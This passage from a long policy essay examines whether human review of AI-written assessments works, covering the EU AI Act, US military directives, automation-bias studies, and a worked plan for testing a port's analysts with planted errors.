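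The Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to its preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The limits of this exclusion are unclear because national security is hard to separate from public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes. The Act might still cover a system that a ministry used for both counter-terrorism and ordinary policing.

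### Military rules

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further intervention, so the judgement may come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to use one. Commanders and operators must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

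That text may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The order, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

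The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, and they quote its provision on training. Under that provision, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", so that they can make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. Like Article 14, the declaration mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, which the Vincennes crew made.

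### Whether weapons rules reach an intelligence report

Directive 3000.09 mostly doesn't cover AI-written reports. It governs weapon systems, and a report on a ship's cargo neither selects a target nor fires at one. Keating recounts an incident that came to light in September 2026, in which the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship based on a false report by an analyst who had used AI. The directive doesn't apply to a boarding party, which isn't an autonomous weapon, and it contains no procedure for checking such a report.

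The directive could apply indirectly if the report led to a strike with a weapon it covers. The operator would then have to act with "appropriate care", which arguably includes asking where the target came from. But this is an inference, and the check would come at the last step, when there may be little time for it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a new definition would be needed to treat the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. DefenseScoop reported that Gallego asked how the revised directive would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

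The Political Declaration covers more because it counts decision-support systems, and systems that collect and combine intelligence data, as military AI. ODNI's Directive 505 is the more specific rule for US intelligence agencies. A commander who uses force based on a report also remains bound by the law of war, whether a person or an AI wrote the report.

### What each rule demands of the person

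The phrase "human oversight" can refer to any of three very different requirements. A rule can require that a person be present, that the person be able to understand the system, or that the person has been shown to catch its errors.

| Rule | Person present | Person able to understand | Person shown to catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, an assigned overseer | Yes, as far as is appropriate and proportionate | No test or minimum catch rate |
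| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, but not necessarily for each shot | Yes, through training and design | Tests of the weapon; no minimum catch rate |
| Political Declaration | Assumes that people use or approve the system | Yes, through training | No |

Under Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system, a regulator could decide that a reviewer who misses nearly every error falls short, and ask for test results. But the article does not specify how well a reviewer must perform.

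The newest and broadest statement of this view came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency next year. One of its proposed guardrails is that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham was talking about AI that might improve itself without human direction, and the statement contains no rules for a duty analyst with a two-page storm assessment. But the analyst also needs both things the guardrail describes, the ability to notice errors and the power to stop them.

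### What would have to be true

For error-catching, the view makes a claim that can be put in numbers. As before, let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *B* be what the organisation gains when a reviewer catches a wrong output, and *D* what it loses when a reviewer rejects a right one. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, review does more good than harm if

*w* × catch rate × *B* > (1 − *w*) × false-alarm rate × *D*.

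Suppose that 50 of the port's 1,000 assessments are wrong and the analyst catches 40 of them. If *B* and *D* are equal, the review does more good than harm only if the analyst raises fewer than 40 false alarms among the 950 correct assessments, a rate of about 4 percent. If *B* is five times *D*, the limit rises to just under 200, or about 21 percent. Reviewers therefore have to catch errors without rejecting too much good advice, and this gets harder as the system improves and *w* falls, unless the remaining errors are very harmful.

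The view also depends on conditions that an organisation can check. The reviewer needs knowledge from outside the output, which the harbour analyst has and a colleague at a distant head office may not. Training has to make reviewers better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just change how often they accept them. In a somewhat encouraging result, Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets relied on algorithmic advice more appropriately than comparable members of the public.

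Making reviewers accountable could lower the share of errors they catch if a mistaken override brings more blame than a mistaken approval. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

If trained reviewers with enough time, local knowledge and real authority still miss most errors, they are not a safeguard against faulty assessments. There could still be good reasons to have someone who answers for a decision or who might refuse to carry it out, but those reasons would not justify telling a harbour master that the assessment had been checked.

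## The case that human review gives false assurance

A harbour master who hears that the duty analyst has checked the storm assessment will probably read it less warily than one who knows it came straight from the software. If the analyst misses most errors, this can be worse than having no analyst, because a wrong assessment will usually reach the harbour master uncorrected and be doubted less. People who think that review gives false assurance may accept that reviewers catch some errors, but they believe that organisations trust review more than its results justify, and then accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

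### Green's argument

The best-known version comes from Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff may depart from its output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let agencies use an algorithm on the assumption that a person can oversee it effectively.
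2. People cannot reliably do this. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart.
3. The algorithm's flaws therefore remain, whatever the policy requires of the reviewer.
4. The policy nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.
5. When a system does harm, the person who approved the output is the obvious one to blame. The agency that chose the system and the company that sold it can avoid responsibility.

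If all five are true, a rule requiring human review can leave the public worse off than having no such rule.

The second premise is a factual claim about people. Green's evidence for it comes largely from people using scores and predictions, including in courts and child-welfare agencies, and predates the widespread use of language models to write assessments. But the argument can also rest on a weaker premise, that agencies don't know whether their reviewers can do the job. A port that has never tested its analysts has no basis for claiming that their review makes the software safe, even if one of them is excellent.

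The fourth premise is harder to test, because nobody records which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. Whether the premise holds also depends on what else the law requires. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy and data of high-risk systems as well as for human oversight, so a provider could not lawfully answer every complaint about a bad model by citing human review.

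### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the justification. Green does not propose letting the software decide without a human.

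Green's proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally an agency starts using a system and someone else then has to show that it is failing, though the person it harmed may not know that software was involved. The port would instead have to show, before using the software, that its analysts could find errors like the airfield forecast in the time they have on a working day. If they couldn't, the port would need a different review process or a different use for the software.

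A requirement like this delays useful systems as well as harmful ones, and the port's existing method, perhaps a tired analyst with a spreadsheet, may never have passed such a test either. Classified military systems are also difficult to approve publicly. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes a different division of duties. The organisation using an AI system would have to ensure that people genuinely collaborate with it, the developer would have to show that it is technically robust, and both would have to monitor it and report failures after release.

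### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. They had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission criticised the control room and the plant's management, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

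Rules can produce the same result. Elish describes how US regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot can't make sense of the situation, the autopilot has still met its standard and only the pilot has failed. At the port, if managers accept a known error rate in the storm software because an analyst reads every assessment, they have made the analyst responsible in advance for every error that gets through.

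Elish doesn't claim that operators are always blameless, or that automation makes flying more dangerous. In another of the cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified her, and its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. The safety driver was also looking down, and police said she was streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

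Human operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The operators had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. A reviewer of AI-written assessments is easier to blame because the error is usually still on the page afterwards, where someone who knows where to look can see it. However, the Florida lawyer who filed the wrong draft is a poor example of a "crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, because he chose the software and could have checked its work.

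People without a real choice may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system blocked options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. They could reject that option but did so in only about 3 percent of decisions, probably because rejecting it couldn't save the drone.

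The people with one option made the fewest mistakes, because the AI had removed the wrong answers. People felt about as responsible with two options as with six. These were volunteers rating their feelings about an imaginary drone, but the result casts some doubt on whether naming a responsible person will make that person read more carefully. An analyst who can only click "approve" is in much the same position as the people with one option.

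### Where the uncertainty goes

Reviewers often check a summary of a summary. Suppose two weather models disagree badly about a storm, and a port's software averages them to get a 30 percent chance of dangerous gusts. A language model describes the gusts as "unlikely", and an analyst passes this on as "low risk, checked". Nobody at the port knows that the weather models disagreed, so the harbour master has no reason to ask about it.

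Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a similar point to Keating about the false report on a Chinese ship's cargo. She said bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data was, or even to ask where it came from, but AI makes it much easier to be confident while having "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

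In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general writing for the Arms Control Association, applies this worry to nuclear weapons. He agrees that only people should decide to launch them, but argues that this agreement distracts from the AI in the surrounding sensors, intelligence systems and planning tools, which could give leaders "false confidence" in what they know. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures, but he thought indirect use was almost certain. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped their understanding of a crisis, and might not have time to ask.

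Petrov could doubt the Soviet missile alert partly because he knew which system had produced it and how new that system was. If he had received only a typed report of five launches, marked as checked, he would have had much less information for judging whether it was true.

Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure of generative AI in any assessment that supports nuclear planning. This would help, but the harbour master could not have learned from an "AI-assisted" label that the forecast was for an airfield. AI software can be designed to attach the original forecast to every claim, and so keep a better record than a busy analyst would. The problem may be harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write about them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that agents act so quickly across many systems that a small mistake can cascade, and a reviewer may only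 read about it afterwards.

### What to compare the reviewer with

Imperfect review can still be useful. If 50 of the port's 1,000 assessments are wrong and the analyst catches 15 of them, the harbour master has 15 fewer bad assessments to act on. The port is better off as long as the analyst's false alarms do less harm than those 15 errors would have done, and everyone else keeps checking as before.

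In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five near the end.

| Who searched | Average found of the five defects the robot missed |
|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 |
| Person checking after the robot | 3.3 |
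| Person working alone | 4.2 |
| Perfect reviewer | 5 |

People who checked the boards after the robot found fewer of the five defects it had missed than people working alone did, even though they searched nearly all of each board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect they paid less attention to what they looked at. But the robot and its reviewer together would have found about 94 of all 96 defects, assuming the reviewer left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone would have found about 81 if they found every kind of defect at the rate they found these five.

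The right comparison depends on what the port is deciding. If it is going to use the software anyway, it should compare reviewed assessments with those the AI produces alone, and even a modest catch rate may justify an analyst's time. If it is deciding whether to buy the software, it should compare reviewed assessments with its current storm assessments. No port has a perfect reviewer, so missed errors are not a reason to abolish review, but they are a reason to be careful about calling an assessment "checked".

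Green's argument is mainly about whether to adopt a system. Showing only that a reviewer improves on the AI alone does not answer it, because the agency might not have adopted that AI without the promise of review.

### When a reviewer makes others check less

The 15 assessments that the analyst catches are also a net gain only if everyone else stays as careful as before. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure, partly because guards may leave the work to one another. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show that the number of guards needs careful thought, but not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

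When one check completely replaces another, it helps only if it catches more errors. Suppose the harbour master at the port would catch 30 percent of the 50 wrong assessments without an analyst, and so act on 35. The port then hires an analyst, and the harbour master stops checking. If the analyst catches 40 percent, the harbour master acts on 30 wrong assessments. If the analyst catches 20 percent, the number rises to 40.

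People who prepare the assessment might also become less careful. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that 187 survey respondents (18.9 percent) described AI as moving work downstream instead of eliminating it. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who sent unreviewed AI output with a warning, which left the recipient to check it. These are complaints about colleagues, so they don't measure how many more errors got through.

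Experiments with pairs of people give mixed results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes earlier studies in which people supervising automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant cross-checked less when they had a partner. In one of these studies, two people together checked no more than one person did alone. In a document-checking study, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

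Cymek's own experiments are more favourable to review. People searched noisy images for a rare letter, a task meant to resemble looking for tumours in mammograms. Second inspectors who could see marks supposedly left by a reliable first inspector spent about 7 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent almost 9. In the final set of images, where those marks were missing, pairs still found an average of 6.06 of the nine targets together, while people working alone found 3.21. Cymek found no sign that second inspectors reduced their effort in a separate experiment where they couldn't see the first inspector's marks. So a port might do better if the harbour master looked at the forecast before seeing the analyst's verdict.

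Checking less can be sensible when the AI is very reliable, but it is dangerous when reviewers don't know how reliable the AI is. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews that people adjusted how much they checked AI output to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, though some didn't notice at the time that they had become less careful. One person recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

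A second person can also make the first more careful. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people writing code with a human partner felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions and used a smaller proportion of AI-generated code. But they worked side by side, and using less AI code doesn't mean they caught more of its mistakes.

### Evidence that would count against this view

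If reviewers caught most planted errors under ordinary working conditions without rejecting much good advice, the claim that people can't do the task would be wrong, at least for that job. To test the argument that other people check less when there is a reviewer, researchers would have to study the whole organisation. They could give the same AI system to similar offices, choose at random which offices get reviewers, and wait a few months for people to get used to the arrangement before counting the wrong assessments each office acts on. If the offices with reviewers acted on far fewer, the reviewers would be giving real protection.

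The claims about legitimacy and blame need different evidence. The first would look weaker if agencies that rely on human review rejected and withdrew faulty systems as readily as other agencies do, and the second if investigators regularly held agencies and vendors to account after failures.

How often reviewers catch errors cannot determine whether an agency should use an algorithm for a particular decision. Even if a police force could accurately predict who will commit a crime, and its reviewers found every mistake in the predictions, the public might still object to officers treating people according to a prediction. Green's requirement for public approval is meant to let the public reject such uses.

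## The case for designing and testing the review

People who want organisations to design and test their reviews accept much of Green's evidence, but they think some arrangements of people, screens and time catch far more errors than others, and that an organisation can find out which ones work in its own offices. They want organisations to design each review for its task, measure how well it works, and stop using it if it fails.

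Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They argue that to detect an error, a reviewer must have the relevant cue, notice it and interpret it correctly. The port's analyst can fail at any of these steps. The assessment may omit that the forecast is for an airfield, the analyst may skim past that detail, or the analyst may read it without knowing that a ridge shelters the airfield. A clearer screen would help with the skimming but would not give the analyst the missing local knowledge.

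Reviewers also need permission to override the assessment, which better screen design cannot give them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

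Much of the research on review designs predates current AI models. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to early 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. They conclude that explaining an AI's output is often not enough to reduce automation bias, and that getting people to verify the output themselves is more promising.

### Recording a judgement first

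Under this design, the analyst would read the forecast, the ship list and the storm plan, write down a provisional recommendation, and only then open the AI's two pages. Someone who sees the AI's recommendation first tends to start from it and look for reasons to agree, which psychologists call anchoring. A written first answer also lets the port check later whether reading the AI's pages improved the analyst's recommendation.

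The older experiments are less conclusive than they look. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people gave verdicts in legal cases based on testimony. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who gave a verdict before seeing it were more accurate than people who gave one afterwards. Because the first group hadn't yet seen the advice, this shows that wrong advice makes verdicts less accurate, but not that giving a verdict first protects people once they see the advice. Romeo and Conti also describe a medical study in which answering before seeing the AI's advice led some readers to cling to their own answer and others to trust the AI too much later on.

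*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either answering before they consulted it or using it from the start. Other doctors graded their diagnoses, evidence and next steps without knowing who had written them. Doctors who answered first averaged 75 percent before consulting the AI and 82 percent after revising their answers. Doctors who used the AI from the start averaged 85 percent, which was not significantly different from 82. However, they scored significantly higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. The AI alone scored 87 percent.

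So when the AI is good, anchoring on it can help. The researchers did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial doesn't show whether answering first helps people catch errors. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it appeared from the transcripts to anchor on them anyway. A port that wants two independent opinions should therefore generate the AI's assessment before anyone enters the analyst's view into the system.

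A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), does show what happens when the AI is wrong. In it, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of the 48 the physician gave up the right answer. Every physician answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show how many would have gone wrong if they had seen it first, but writing down a correct answer did not guarantee that a physician would keep it.

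### Prompts that force a pause

The software could also require the analyst to answer a question, such as "Which place is this forecast for?", before approving an assessment. Researchers call devices like this cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti summarise, people had to ask for the AI's answer, wait for it, or give their own first. These devices reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people trusted and preferred the versions that required less thought.

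Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on longer documents in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks. Three of the tasks contained errors the researchers had added, and two contained none. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

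None of the prompts did significantly better than having no prompt, although the paper's abstract reports that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, which accepted it most often. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without a prompt.

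Participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, so a port that chose its prompt by asking analysts which one they liked might choose the worst. A narrow question about a known weakness, like the one about the forecast's location, may work better than a general invitation to think, but someone would have to test that.

Reminding people of their responsibility may do little to make them check AI output more carefully. In a study of personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues, also covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people checked AI recommendations more thoroughly after learning that the AI could make errors. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

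### Evidence in place of a verdict

If a recommendation biases reviewers towards it, the software could stop making recommendations. Under a proposal called evaluative AI, it would instead list the evidence for and against each option. At the port, the options would include closing only the outer berths. The analyst would have to reach a verdict instead of approving one. This takes some of the time the software was supposed to save, and a list can also mislead. For example, the airfield forecast would still appear under the reasons for staying open.

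Experiments have more often put evidence next to a verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Each person saw eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. They could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some people also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while a control group got only the verdict and a certainty score.

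About two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, which linked to evidence on other websites, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked. A port could cheaply put the wind forecast and a map of the weather station next to the recommendation, and this result suggests that analysts would look at them.

Looking at the evidence did not prevent errors, however. People still used the AI's verdict 36 percent of the time when it was wrong and rejected it 27 percent of the time when it was right. The control group was more likely than the other two groups to open all the evidence (83 percent, against 55 and 57 percent), but it used wrong verdicts about as often. All the groups saw a verdict, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the software withheld one.

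### Explanations and citations

An explanation should help the reviewer see where the AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, because people may take the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is sound. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

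Newer studies have not shown that explanations generally reduce over-reliance on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring and found that both tutors and online participants made more mistakes when they saw a wrong suggestion than when they saw none. This held whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Warren and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the fuller display did not help people find the AI's mistakes.

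Citations can help reviewers catch an AI's errors, but they can also mislead them. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. The AI was right 93 percent of the time when most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and 66 percent of the time when they thought none did, so checking the sources gave physicians useful information. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 where they thought none did.

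These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some wrong answers may have been plausible enough to persuade the physician even without one. Still, the airfield forecast would be this kind of source. It does give a 10 percent chance of gusts above 50 knots before 9 p.m., so an analyst who clicks on the citation will find the number and feel reassured.

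*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This is a likely reason for the mixed results. A paragraph about how the model weighed wind, ships and rules adds to the analyst's reading without providing anything to check. A note such as "Wind: airport forecast, 5 a.m., eight miles inland" takes two seconds to read and could expose the error.

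### A second reviewer

The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions. It distinguishes between having a second person review the first one's decision and having two people judge separately, without knowing each other's answers. Cymek's inspection experiments support having the two people judge separately.

In theory, a second reviewer helps a great deal. If each analyst catches 60 percent of errors, their misses are independent, and either can send an assessment back, together they catch

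1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84,

or 84 percent. Their false alarms add up too, so two analysts who each wrongly flag 4 percent of correct assessments would together flag almost 8 percent.

Two people who read the same pages tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each analyst catches 90 percent of them, while half are hard and each catches 30 percent. Each analyst then catches 60 percent of all errors. Together they catch 99 percent of the easy errors but only 51 percent of the hard ones, or 75 percent overall. A harbour pilot would probably be a better second reviewer than another analyst, because the pilot knows different things.

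Naming two people can also leave it unclear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles for a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave the work to the other. According to *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, pairs in one monitoring study who got no individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone. The port should therefore record each analyst's verdict separately and tell each of them what they missed.

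### Critics and competing hypotheses

A port could instead assign one person to argue against every assessment. Intelligence analysts have a more structured method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. They list the possible explanations or outcomes, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look for evidence that would rule one out rather than support a favourite.

At the port, the hypotheses might be that gusts at the outer berths will or will not stay below 50 knots until 9 p.m. The airfield forecast is consistent with both, because it is weak evidence about the berths until someone knows how the two places differ. A reading from the breakwater gauge would distinguish between the hypotheses. The method could therefore expose the forecast's weakness even if nobody had noticed the word "airfield", provided the analyst asked what the forecast implied for the berths.

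There is less trial evidence for this design than for the others. In the closest example, a trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI compared its own view with the doctor's and criticised both. Doctors who had answered first saw this comparison automatically, and those who used the AI from the start could ask for it. Scores rose, but the trial had no group that used the AI without the critique, so the improvement may have come from the AI's diagnoses alone. An AI critic would also work poorly if it read the analyst's draft and leaned towards agreeing with it.

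### Planted errors in everyday work

Airport security has long tested its screeners during normal work. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people attentive in jobs where real failures are rare, and notes that it also produces data on each person's performance. The EDPS gives no figures for how much detection improves.

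The performance data may be worth having even if detection doesn't improve. A port can't rely on a catch rate from somebody else's experiment, because its analysts, software and deadlines are different.

Planting errors in written assessments is harder than planting them in X-ray images. Software can add a gun to the X-ray image of any bag, but someone who changes the wind forecast in an assessment may have to change six other sentences to match. The port also has to make sure that nobody acts on a false assessment. One person, say the deputy harbour master, should know where each planted error is and reveal it before the assessment leaves the analyst's desk.

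### A test plan for the port

The port first needs to decide what catch rate would be good enough. Suppose that before it bought the software, its analysts wrote the assessments themselves and about 10 in every 1,000 were wrong. The software gets 50 in 1,000 wrong. To do no worse than the old method, review must stop at least 40 of those 50, which is a catch rate of 80 percent. More generally, if the software makes *E* errors and the port will tolerate *T* of them,

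required catch rate = 1 − *T/E*.

The port also limits false alarms to 10 percent of correct assessments. At that rate, analysts would wrongly reject 95 assessments a year. That is acceptable if catching an error saves five times as much as a false alarm costs.

The deputy then takes 400 old assessments, has people who know the harbour confirm that they are correct, and plants one error in each of 200 of them. Every planted error should be serious enough to change the decision.

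| Kind of error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | An invented mooring limit | 40 |
| Old or faulty data | A reading from the frozen tide gauge, presented as current | 40 |
| Bad reasoning | A 5 percent chance in each hour reported as 5 percent for the evening | 40 |
| Poor fit with the decision | A forecast for the airfield used for the berths | 40 |
| Omission | No mention of the gas tanker due at eight | 40 |

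Eight analysts each review 50 assessments, with the same documents and twenty minutes they get on a working day. They have to write down what is wrong. Rejecting an assessment out of vague unease, or for a different reason, does not count as a catch. Ghosh and colleagues scored their participants similarly, by comparing written feedback with a list of planted errors.

A smaller test would give the port a much less precise estimate of the catch rate. For each test size, the table gives the range of true catch rates consistent with the result (the 95 percent Wilson interval).

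| | 20 planted errors | 200 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Result if analysts catch 80% | 16 caught | 160 caught |
| Range of plausible true catch rates | 58% to 92% | 74% to 85% |
| Catches needed for the whole range to be above 80% | 20 | 172 |
| Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | 12% | 97% |

With 20 planted errors, a result of 80 percent could come from analysts who normally miss two in five errors or only one in twelve. To pass, analysts would have to catch all 20, so even those who normally catch 90 percent would usually fail. With 200 planted errors, the port can set a pass mark of 172. By the same method, it can be confident that the false-alarm rate is below 10 percent if analysts wrongly flag no more than 11 of the 200 correct assessments.

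These ranges assume that the results are independent of one another. They are too narrow if two of the eight analysts are much weaker than the rest, or if many of the planted errors are similar. With only 25 planted errors per analyst, the port learns about its review as a whole but not much about any one analyst.

An overall catch rate can also hide a weakness in one kind of error. If analysts catch only 8 of the 40 errors that concern fit but 152 of the other 160, they score 80 percent overall while missing four in five errors like the airfield forecast. The port should therefore also set a minimum catch rate for each kind of error. With only 40 errors of one kind, catching 32 would still leave a range of about 65 to 90 percent for the true rate.

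Analysts will probably be more alert during the test than in their daily work, because they know they are being tested and soon notice that half the assessments are wrong. After the test, the port therefore also plants 20 errors a year in live assessments. This raises the share of wrong assessments only from 5 to about 7 percent, which limits the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about.

Twenty errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but enough to detect a large drop. If the true rate were still 80 percent, analysts would catch fewer than 12 of the 20 only about 1 percent of the time. If it had fallen to 50 percent, they would catch fewer than 12 about 75 percent of the time. It would therefore be reasonable to stop relying on the review if analysts caught fewer than 12.

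The port needs to decide in advance what stopping would mean. If analysts fail only on fit, it could connect the software to the breakwater gauge and repeat that part of the test. If they fail on every part, it could go back to writing its own assessments, but only while it still has people who know how. Gaube and colleagues leave open what an organisation should do when effective oversight isn't achievable.

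### Objections

Testing costs money. At twenty minutes each, 400 reviews take about 133 hours, or almost 17 hours per analyst, and someone has to write the 200 errors. Ports could share errors of arithmetic or sourcing, but not errors that depend on local knowledge. For a port that can't afford this, *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* suggests a possible first step, a short trial in which reviewers use only a checklist and record their judgement before opening the AI's. This would show how often the AI changes reviewers' minds, but it would not produce a catch rate, so it would not justify telling the harbour master that the review works.

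Review also takes time that a decision-maker may not have. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's output added about a minute and a half per case among doctors who followed the instructions. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, concede that review can delay urgent decisions, and propose matching its depth to the level of risk. That seems sensible for a port, which has many calm days and a few dangerous ones. But the port can't use the software's risk score to choose which assessments get a full review. The airfield assessment gave a 10 percent chance of dangerous gusts, well under the limit, so it would have looked routine. A random sample of apparently calm days should also get the full review.

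Analysts may learn to recognise the tests. If every planted error is an odd number in the second paragraph, they will look there and neglect everything else, and the catch rate will rise while the review gets worse. The deputy can base new errors on mistakes the software has made, and vary their place and timing. The port can also compare the catch rate on planted errors with the rate on real errors found later. If analysts catch 90 percent of the planted errors but miss most of the real ones, the test no longer measures how well they catch real errors.

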